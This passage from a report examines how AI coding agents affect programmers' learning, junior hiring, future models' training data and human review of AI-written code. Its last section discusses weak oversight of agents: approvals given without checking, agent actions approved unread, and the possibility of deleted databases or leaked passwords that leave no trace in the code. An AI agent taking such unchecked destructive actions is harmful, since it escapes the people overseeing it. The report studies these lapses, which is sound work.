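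In their trial, 131 adults each worked on three Python tasks, one with this adaptive tutor, one with a tutor that only asked questions and one with a tutor that answered everything. The adaptive tutor required as much judgement as the question-only one and frustrated people less, so they would be more likely to keep using it. But the trial compared how people worked with the tutors, not how well they could program afterwards. Asking for an attempt first therefore has good support from research on teaching in general, but less from trials of AI tutors.

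Programmers may also choose an agent that does the work over a learning mode. ChatGPT and Claude Code both offer learning modes, which Shen and Tamkin mention but did not test. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognised that they understood less of their code when they used the agent, but still preferred it for new tasks. One student reported rarely reviewing the agent's changes, despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

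## Entry-level jobs as the source of experienced programmers

Most programmers learn much of their trade at work. A company that hires a junior programmer gets some working code now and, if she stays, an experienced programmer later. Coding agents can write that code without training anyone. If companies respond by hiring fewer juniors, they may save money for years before they notice that experienced programmers have become scarce.

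### Who pays for a junior's training

Suppose a company pays a junior programmer $80,000 a year, and senior colleagues spend $30,000 worth of their time helping her (the numbers are invented). Her work is worth $90,000, so the company loses $20,000 a year. After two years she produces work worth $150,000 for a salary of $130,000, and the company gains $20,000 a year. It recovers the $40,000 it lost if she stays for another two years.

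But most of what she has learned is useful to any software company. A competitor can offer her $140,000 and still make a profit, since it paid nothing for her training. If she accepts, the first company loses $40,000. Each company therefore has a reason to train fewer juniors than the industry needs and to recruit people others have trained.

The economist Gary Becker's classic answer was that trainees can pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. In the example, the company would break even from the start if she began on $60,000. Now suppose agents do routine programming so cheaply that her early work is worth only $50,000 a year. The company loses $60,000 a year while she trains, and she would have to stay six more years, instead of two, to repay it. For the company to break even from the start, she would have to begin on $20,000, which few people could live on. The economist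 Luis Garicano has called this the "AI Becker problem".

An AI coding assistant could make a junior programmer more productive and so cheaper to train. This helps her get hired only if she adds enough to what a senior colleague could do with an agent alone.

### Employment of young workers

The best-known evidence that companies are hiring fewer young people because of AI comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. Software development is in the most exposed group, along with accounting and customer service.

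Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology suggests this is because dismissing staff loses the know-how a company needs to use AI well, while waiting for people to leave achieves the same reduction in a few years. The Bank of Canada found that people in jobs highly exposed to AI have had more trouble getting hired but not keeping their jobs.

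The 19% covers exposed jobs in general, not just programming, and it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, reports that in the same payroll data the number of young software developers fell notably, while the number of older developers held steady or grew. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall for young US developers at 20%. The 20% is a fall in the number employed, so the comparable figure for exposed jobs in general is 11%, not 19%.

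ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative of employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In a large Census Bureau survey it was only 2 points, which is compatible with no gap. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the disagreement matters less for them than for, say, teachers.

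Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used a monthly household survey to study US programmers of all ages. Employment in programming-heavy occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. After allowing for slower growth in the industries that employ programmers, the slowdown was about 3 percentage points a year, which over three years adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer programming jobs than the old trend implied. Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve, do not count these as jobs that AI eliminated from the economy, since many of the people who would have held them presumably found other work. The estimate is also sensitive to who counts as a programmer, and about half of the results lost statistical significance when they made the group a quarter larger or smaller.

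The pattern in France resembles the American one. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

The Canadian evidence is less clear. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that Canada's weak youth job market was worst for teenagers, who seldom compete for programming jobs. But programming may differ from the rest of the economy. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. According to Redim's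 summary, the gains in coding-intensive professions went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of workers under 30 stagnated.

### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay people now to build a product that will earn money later. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate increases started but before ChatGPT's release. In one of them, Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation of the payroll data flawed.

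Timing is also the best argument against blaming interest rates, because the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate for the most exposed group barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But they measured sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so the adjustment could miss much of the effect on software companies.

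Software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time online. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, employment in programming-heavy industries was about where its earlier growth trend would have put it. Overhiring could explain much of those industries' later stagnation, but it does not explain why programmers became a smaller share of the workforce within industries. Among young workers, jobs exposed to AI had already lost their pandemic advantage by November 2022, and they then fell behind by about another 17 points.

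A 2022 tax change made hiring programmers in the US more expensive by requiring companies to deduct research spending, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of immediately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations. The tax change therefore can't explain the wider pattern, but it could still have reduced the number of jobs for young programmers. Crane and Soto's evidence is more relevant to programmers, because they also found that programmer employment slowed in industries that employ relatively few programmers, where the tax change probably mattered less.

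Remote work could hurt juniors because a company that can employ a programmer at home may also be able to employ a cheaper one abroad, and because a junior who works at home may learn less from colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even among jobs that people cannot do remotely, so offshoring cannot fully explain it. But they acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found a much weaker link with AI after accounting for remote work.

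Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for the most exposed group shrinks from 18 to 9 points. The smaller number is more accurate if graduates have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

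Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum compared companies, tracking 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, according to AI World. Junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI, while senior employment kept growing. Those firms may also have overhired in 2021, so this comparison doesn't establish whether AI caused the slowdown either.

AI probably explains more of the decline since 2024 than of the initial fall. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues add further controls, the decline in the payroll data becomes notable only in 2024. The gap that Crane and Soto find for programmers also widens mainly from mid-2024. By then the models were much better and more companies used them. The cause affects whether junior hiring will recover by itself, but graduates who weren't hired missed out on training at work whether the reason was interest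 rates or AI agents.

### Vacancies for programmers

Demand for programmers has begun to recover, but mostly for experienced ones. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, US job advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%. Software advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026.

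Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) classified software job advertisements by their tasks and requirements and found that, in early 2026, only 4.5% were for entry-level jobs and 69.3% were for senior ones. The entry-level share was already small, so this figure doesn't show a collapse in junior hiring. In technology jobs, the entry-level share fell by only about one percentage point between 2019 and 2025, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the senior share rose by 9. Companies probably recruit many graduates through internships and university visits, which these figures would miss.

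The fall in mid-level jobs may be just as bad for training. These jobs typically ask for two to four years of experience, so they are the next step for juniors. The share of technology job advertisements asking for at least five years of experience also rose, from 37% in 2022 to 42% in 2025, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze*.

Students may respond by choosing other subjects. A student who starts a four-year computer science degree in 2026 will look for a job in 2030, so a fall in enrolment now could leave companies short of graduates once they want to hire again.

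### How fewer juniors become fewer experts

A cut in junior hiring reduces the number of experienced programmers slowly, as a hypothetical example illustrates. A country has 100 experienced programmers, and 4% of them leave the profession each year. Companies hire five juniors a year, of whom four become experienced after eight years and one gives up. The four who become experienced each year replace the four who leave, so the total stays at 100.

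Then companies permanently cut their intake by 20%, from five juniors a year to four. For eight years, the number of experienced programmers doesn't change, because everyone who becomes experienced in that time started before the cut. After that, only 3.2 people a year join them. The number of experienced programmers n years later is

80 + 20 × 0.96ⁿ

Eighteen years after the cut, n is 10 and the total is about 93. It tends towards 80, because at that level the 4% leaving is 3.2, which again equals the number joining.

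The result also depends on how many juniors become competent and how long they take:

| Change | New experts a year | Experts after 18 years | Experts in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% fewer juniors | 3.2 | 93 | 80 |
| Same intake, but 60% become competent instead of 80% | 3 | 92 | 75 |
| 20% fewer juniors, and 60% become competent | 2.4 | 87 | 60 |
| 20% fewer juniors, but all become competent | 4 | 100 | 100 |
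| 20% fewer juniors, but new ones need only five years | 3.2 | 99 | 80 |

A company could hire as many juniors as ever and still contribute to a shortage of experienced programmers if those juniors spend their early years approving an agent's work without understanding it. Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Conversely, better training could fully make up for a cut in hiring.

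The delay makes the problem hard to correct. When salaries for experienced programmers start to rise, companies will have a reason to train more juniors, but those juniors will need years to become experienced. In the meantime, companies could persuade more of their experts to stay. If only 3.2% left each year instead of 4%, the smaller intake would be enough to keep the number of experts at 100.

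The 20% in the example is hypothetical. Employment of young people in exposed US jobs has fallen by 11%, and the 19% gap is larger only because employment in other jobs grew. Someone who can't find a programming job at 23 may also find one at 27, which would only delay her training. But if the 20% fall in employment for young developers lasts and few of them enter the field later, the example may be roughly right.

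### Faster training and lower demand

One reply is that juniors will become experts sooner because an assistant can answer their questions all day. In the example, cutting training from eight years to five postpones the shortage by about ten years. For three years, people on the old and new schedules finish training at the same time, which briefly raises the total to 109. The total still tends towards 80 because shorter training doesn't increase the number of people who enter each year. If they also spend the three years they save working as experts, the long-run total is higher. An annual departure rate of 4% means an average of 25 years as an expert, so with 3.2 new experts a year, extending that to 28 years would give a total of about 90 (3.2 × 28).

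The evidence that assistants help novices most comes mostly from measuring how novices perform while using them. In a call centre that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 30% for novice and less-skilled staff, compared with 15% for staff overall. In another study, GitHub Copilot sped up less experienced programmers the most. Neither result shows how soon novices could do an expert's work.

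Assistants may also be least useful for the slowest part of training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that AI can replace what a new graduate knows more easily than what a senior colleague knows. A trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs, also described by SIEPR, fits this idea too. Weaker entrepreneurs earned less with an AI adviser than without one, because they tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business.

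The other reply is that 80 experts may be enough if each can do more with AI. Whether companies need fewer programmers depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If one programmer can do the work of two, companies need half as many to write the same amount of software, but the same number to write twice as much. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that past productivity improvements led to cheaper and better software, new products and more developers.

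AI may not follow that pattern. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years without significantly lowering their selling prices. If firms keep the savings, demand is less likely to grow. Most of these firms don't sell software, though, and competition might force prices down later.

For now, companies seem to want more experts. Programming employment was still growing in Crane and Soto's data, and most new vacancies are for senior people. This is some evidence that AI has not yet made experience less valuable, but today's vacancies are a poor guide to how many experts companies will need in eighteen years.

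### Making it worthwhile to train juniors

An employer that still wants to hire juniors can try to make training cheaper, keep the people it trains longer, or share the cost with other employers.

The employer can make training cheaper by letting an assistant answer routine questions, which saves senior colleagues' time for decisions that need experience. In the first example, halving the cost of their help from $30,000 to $15,000 would cut the company's annual loss on a junior whose work is worth $50,000 from $60,000 to $45,000. The company would still lose money unless she also did work that an agent can't do cheaply, such as investigating a failure that involves several systems, finding out from users what they need, or checking an agent's change and explaining why it is safe. These tasks would also give her more practice in judgement than routine code did, if somebody experienced reviews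 her conclusions.

The call-centre study is the clearest of these results from a real workplace. Novices improved a lot with an assistant, but the most skilled staff solved no more problems and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Giving everyone an assistant therefore has limits, and an employer that wants future experts would also have to check what novices can do without one.

To keep juniors longer, employers can raise their pay quickly as they improve, so that competitors' offers are less attractive. Some might ask employees to repay training costs if they leave early. This protects the employer, but it can trap a junior in a bad job, including one where she isn't learning much.

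Sharing the cost deals with the incentive problem more directly. If every software company paid into a fund that reimbursed the companies that train juniors, a company could no longer avoid the cost by recruiting from its competitors. The fund would have to pay for what juniors learn, not just for hiring them, or companies could collect the money and let agents do the work. A test of unaided debugging after two years would be a better basis for payment than the amount of code a junior had delivered.

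## Will future models run short of human-written training data?

A shortage of public answers could affect AI models as well as people. The argument that it will goes like this:

1. Coding models need fresh material written by people.
2. The public supply of that material is shrinking.
3. Nothing else can replace it.
4. Future models will therefore stop improving, or get worse.

The second premise is true of questions and answers, given Stack Overflow's decline. It is less clearly true of code, because programmers still publish plenty of it, though AI writes a growing share.

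AI companies can train every future model on Stack Overflow's existing archive, so a lack of new questions can't by itself make models worse at anything the archive covers. Models could still fall behind as software changes, or get worse if poor data displaced good data.

By a data shortage, researchers often mean that ever larger models need more text than people have written, as *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes. That would be a problem even if Stack Overflow were as busy as it was in 2014. The worry about public programming knowledge is narrower and mainly concerns text on recent software.

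General programming knowledge goes out of date slowly. Someone who learned to program in 2015 can still spot a loop that runs one time too many, but can't know the function names in a library released last month. The same is true of a model whose training data ended before the release.

### Better models, fewer questions

Coding models have improved very fast since 2022, which suggests that their progress has not depended on a steady supply of new public answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks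 with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Between December 2024 and September 2026, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by 95%.

The exact horizons are uncertain, but the trend is not very sensitive to how METR calculates it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but if the 27-hour horizon were overstated by that much, the true figure would still be nearly 12 hours.

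Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a programming task many times, a computer tests each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Nobody has to write an example solution, though people or software must still supply the tasks and tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

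These results refute the claim that coding models in general stop improving when people stop posting on Stack Overflow, but they don't show that models can do without human-written material. Throughout this period, AI companies still had public code and the Stack Overflow archive, and they probably had private data that outsiders can't examine. More public answers might have improved the models further.

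A long task also needn't involve recent software, so a model with a 27-hour horizon could still misuse a library released last month. Progress on work that is hard to check is another gap. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

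*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) provides more direct evidence that general ability carries over to unfamiliar code. It tested models on classes, which are units of code that bundle data with the functions that use it. Some classes came from projects that existed before the models' training data ended, and others came from later projects. The differences in performance were small and mostly not statistically significant. The paper calls this result suggestive because the later code may have included copies of older code. New projects are also an easier test than new libraries, because a new project can rely entirely on old libraries.

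### Functions that changed

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested what 13 models know about changes in three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Its roughly 124,000 questions covered 29 versions. Some questions asked for a missing function call in real code, some for the name of a function that matched a description, and some for the arguments a function takes. The next table compares scores, out of 100, for functions that stayed the same in every version with scores for those that were added, removed or altered.

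| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The gap was widest for the newest versions. Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to a model's training cutoff did not explain this. A likely reason is that programmers had written less code with those versions by the time companies collected the training data. If so, the amount of public code that uses a function matters, as well as whether any exists.

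Telling a model which version to use made no measurable difference. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still widened towards newer versions at the same rate. This makes sense, because a model can't work out by reasoning that a maintainer has renamed a function.

Even so, newer models have narrowed the gap. When asked to name PyTorch functions from a description, GPT-4.1 did 25 points worse on changed functions than on unchanged ones, and GPT-5.5 did 8 points worse. Some of this improvement probably came from newer training data that covered more of the tested versions. A future model would need similar data about future versions, which the pessimist fears will be missing.

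These three libraries are also among the most widely used in Python, so the test is fairly easy compared with one on rare libraries. *Option-GRPO* (2026) used 12 software development kits (sets of tools for building on a particular product). All 12 came out before the training data of Qwen3-32B, an open model, ended in about February 2025, but the model recalled so little about them that the researchers count them as unseen. Some were also unfamiliar to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For models to learn a library, it therefore has to be published early enough and enough people have to use it in public.

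A widely used new library will probably be in the next round of training data, but one with few users may never be covered well. For example, researchers used to test models on TorchData, a library from December 2021, because the models of the time had not been trained on it. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) notes that recent models may already have been trained on TorchData, and instead uses two libraries first released in 2024.

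### Do models prefer old packages?

If models work better with popular tools, programmers have a reason to choose them, which leads to more public code for the next models to learn from. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that this could keep today's popular tools dominant. They gave five models 3,011 LeetCode problems in nine programming languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% in Python on the first attempt, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two much less common languages.

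The gap is real but probably overstates the difficulty for someone using an agent. Most failures in the rare languages were compile errors, meaning the computer couldn't turn the code into a program. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this way in 2,824 of its 3,011 attempts in Erlang. One repeated mistake could cause that many failures, and an agent would see the error message and try again. Gu and colleagues did pass error messages back in a separate test with coding tools. Niche tools still often needed 5 to 10 rounds of correction, compared with one or two for mainstream ones.

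Models also tend to choose familiar packages when nobody tells them what to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models Python tasks. The reference solutions to 305 tasks did not need NumPy, but models used it in at least one response to 192 of those tasks. Across 525 tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models tested were old, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5. The prompt told them to use an external library, but changing that instruction did not alter the main results.

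Later evidence is more mixed. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added a new library in only 1.3% of their pull requests, but their 2,128 additions covered 1,119 different libraries. Agents working on existing projects mostly inherit the choices of the people who started them, so this is weak evidence of what agents would choose for a new project.

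Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested which tools Claude Fable 5 picks for new projects. The company, which sells such tests to makers of programming tools, sent the model 810 requests like "add caching" through Anthropic's coding agent. For connecting JavaScript programs to databases, the model picked Drizzle 13 times and its established competitor Prisma once. In 21.4% of all picks, it wrote the feature itself instead of using someone else's tool, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same requests.

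Newer tools can therefore overtake older ones, at least once enough people have written about them. But an agent that writes its own code doesn't add a public example of how to use a package, so heavier use of agents could leave rare packages with even fewer examples.

### What could replace a public answer

A Stack Overflow answer typically includes an example, an explanation and some sign that the solution works. Other sources can provide some of these. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested which information helps a model use an unfamiliar function. It gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, different kinds of help with 1,670 tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts.

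| Information about the function | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of its behaviour | 3.2% |
| Name and arguments | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and arguments | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples also helped more than names and arguments in the other five models tested. For functions that had changed, adding the current arguments to the examples raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.4%, perhaps because the examples alone didn't make the change clear.

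An AI model wrote the examples from each function's documentation and argument list, and the researchers ran them where possible to check them. So examples, the most useful part of a public answer, don't have to come from a person, provided somebody has documented the function. The researchers built the tasks from the same information, which could make the examples look more useful than they are. Fresh examples lowered the scores but didn't change the main findings.

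Documentation mostly explains what a function should do. If a charting package puts February's figures under March, its manual won't include the error until somebody notices it. The source code contains the error, but a model that reads the code has to recognise that it is a mistake. Public questions and bug reports record what went wrong when people used the package.

Tests can find some of these faults before users report them. A company could install a new library, have a model attempt thousands of tasks with it and train on the results. Those results would contain new information about the library, because a call to a function that doesn't exist fails no matter what the model learned earlier. *Option-GRPO* uses reinforcement learning to adapt a general model to rare software kits. But if a model misunderstands what a chart should show and writes both the code and the test, the test may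 pass anyway. Tests also tend to miss faults that nobody thought to look for, such as a program slowly running out of memory over three weeks.

**Synthetic data** is training material that models generate. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) creates it from the source code of projects that a model has not seen. One use is for companies' private libraries, which had no public threads even long before Stack Overflow declined. Any method that works for these libraries should also help with a new public library.

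**Looking things up** avoids retraining. A coding agent can read the documentation for the installed version and search for known faults, which makes this the best option for a library released last month. But it works only if the agent does the search. Cipollone and colleagues, who tested models without tools, argue that a model that hasn't learned of a change will often use an older function that still runs, so no error prompts it to check. The harm may be small while the old function works, and a tool could avoid relying on the agent to check by always supplying the current documentation.

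The small model in *NovelAPIBench* did worse with search results than with only the relevant information, even when the search had found the right function. Training the model on other functions helped it use information it was given, but hardly helped when it was given none. General ability and current information therefore complement each other.

An agent also can't look up a fix that nobody has published. If programmers solve their problems privately, each agent may have to work out the same fix again. That might take only a few minutes, so the loss would often be wasted effort rather than a worse program.

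**Paid experts** can write difficult tasks, correct a model's answers and explain why one design is safer than another. At a hypothetical $100 per answer, paying them to answer as many questions as people asked in November 2022 (109,120) would cost about $11 million a month, which a large AI company could afford. But experts can answer only the questions they receive, and the useful questions come from people who run into unexpected problems. Many of those questions are in private sessions with assistants.

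### Training on text from other models

Model collapse is a more drastic way for models to get worse. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2024 by training successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a loop in which a model trains on real data and generates synthetic data, the next model trains partly or wholly on that synthetic data, and the process repeats.

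Suppose 1,000 real pieces of code include two that use a rare feature. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new pieces, which replace the real ones. On average two of these will use the feature, but there is about a 13.5% chance that none will (0.998^1000). If that happens, no later model can learn the feature from this data. If each new model trains on the previous model's output, the chance that the feature disappears within five generations is a little over half. A feature in 500 of the original pieces would almost certainly survive. Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn.

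The main reply is to keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. In the example, the two original pieces would stay in the training data permanently. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes research which found that this can keep the error from growing without limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified case where the data follow a bell curve, that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replaces real data in every generation. Keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

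Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to mix real and synthetic data, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including any increase in error and the loss of rare cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of real data. If a company adds 9,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 real ones, the resulting model could be better than one trained on the 1,000 alone and still count as collapsed, because 10,000 real examples would have been better. The company should still use the synthetic examples if the other 9,000 real ones don't exist.

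AI companies have no reason to delete their archives of human-written text, so model-written text is unlikely to replace it entirely. But those archives contain only what people have already written. For a library released next year, models could write most of the text from the start, leaving few human examples to keep. Companies would then have to rely on documentation and on running the code to remove mistakes.

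Average scores may hide the damage done by training on synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* trained a small Llama model on accumulated synthetic data for school mathematics, and found that this could reinforce the model's strongest skills while weakening others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that rare cases disappear first. If the same happens with code, a model's average score could rise because it improved at Python, even as it got worse at an obscure toolkit.

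AI-written text is also getting into the sources that companies use for training, though it is hard to say how much. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) analysed 3.8 million answers from 170 sites in Stack Overflow's network, excluding Stack Overflow itself. From the second quarter of 2023, 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. To check for ordinary changes in language, Liu made 1,000 lists of equally common words. The largest rise for any list was about 7%.

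This does not mean that AI wrote 14% of the answers, because the words were uncommon to begin with and people may have picked some of them up from reading AI text. The rise also varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, use of the words rose by about 29% relative to similarly common words, while on the most edited third it did not rise. The difference was more closely related to how often authors edited their own answers than to how often other people edited them. Authors who keep improving their answers may have had less use for a model.

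The largest increases were mostly on small sites about particular products and technologies, such as the online-shop software Magento. If the words do reflect AI use, generated text is most common where there is little human text to outweigh it. *Position* (2026) raises a similar concern about languages with few written sources, where generated text can easily overwhelm the real data. Liu suggests that the share of AI text in training data could vary widely by site, but he did not test this or measure the answers' accuracy.

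### Who gets the new data

When a library renames a function, 50,000 people (an invented figure) might run into the same error while using one company's assistant within a week. In many of those sessions, the company could see the error, the attempted fix and whether the program then ran. That record could be better than a public thread, where people often don't say whether a fix worked. A developer of an open competitor, who can't see those sessions, might find only a few public bug reports.

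The shortage would then affect some developers much more than others, whereas a public thread about the renamed function would have helped them all equally.

Session logs are an imperfect replacement, even for the company that has them. Users may refuse to let it train on their conversations, and businesses have good reasons to keep their code private. The company also can't always tell from a log whether an answer was right, because a program that runs may still be wrong, and a user who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up.

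On *LibEvoBench*, Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download, had a larger gap on changed functions than the leading closed models. This could mean that closed companies had better recent data, but Qwen3.5 was also weaker on unchanged functions, and the test doesn't show which companies trained on private sessions.

Developers of open models can partly catch up by training on the output of closed models. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that small models trained this way often fail on rare knowledge, so the method probably passes on general programming skill better than details of an obscure library. These developers can also run new libraries themselves, although that takes computing power.

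Stack Overflow also sells access to its content. Contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse posts if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Liu notes that the network's downloadable archives are a common source of training data. OpenAI and Google still made deals with the company, and these may offer more convenient access and less legal risk. Buyers get very little new material. At the September 2026 rate of new questions, Stack Overflow would need about 2,000 years to double its archive of roughly 24 million questions.

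Stack Overflow is also trying to collect knowledge from agents. In late 2026, it announced a ChatGPT plugin for Stack Overflow for Agents, its exchange where agents share solutions. If an agent posts a fix after running it successfully, other agents could reuse it, and the post would contain real information about the software even though no person wrote it. The post would add to public programming knowledge only if everyone could read and correct it.

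Some programmers already publish their sessions with AI assistants, as did the projects that Fang and colleagues studied, but these are few compared with the number of sessions a popular assistant handles. An assistant company could do more by publishing the errors its users encounter most often after each library release, along with fixes that worked, while leaving out private code. Maintainers would learn what confuses people, but competitors could also train on the list, so the company has little commercial reason to publish it.

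## Will enough people be able to check AI-written software?

A model with all the training data it needs can still write software that does the wrong thing. Suppose an online shop refunds customers who return goods within 30 days of delivery, and a coding agent has rewritten the refund program. Human oversight of that change has five parts:

| Part of oversight | In the refund program |
|---|---|
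| Knowing what the program should do | The 30 days run from delivery, not from the order |
| Reading code | Seeing that the program counts from the order date |
| Finding faults | Thinking to try a parcel that took three weeks to arrive |
| Judging design | Noticing that the rule now appears in four places, so a later change may miss one |
| Authority to refuse | Being able to stop the release, even if a manager has promised it for Friday |

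Different people can do different parts of the checking. A shop manager who can't read code may know the refund rule better than the programmer. But finding a fault achieves little if nobody involved can stop the release.

### Approval without checking

Anyone with permission can approve a change without understanding it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of approval records at a financial technology startup, notes that reviews also spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, which a count of approvals can't measure. An approval may even be for an older version of the code. GitHub can cancel approvals when the code changes later, but only if the project has turned on that setting.

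Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before they run a command or open a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Reading the code can't make up for failing to check actions, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

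Public records of reviews are easy to misread. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. But many of these went to projects where reviews may be rare. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. At least one human reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

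The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on pull requests written by people. The rest included remarks such as "thanks", so a recorded human review doesn't show that anyone checked the code.

### Why competent checkers might become scarce

The worry about oversight rests on three premises:

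1. People need to check AI-written code.
2. Checking takes skill, which people gain through practice.
3. AI reduces that practice.

If all three are true, competent checkers will become scarcer while the amount of code that needs checking grows.

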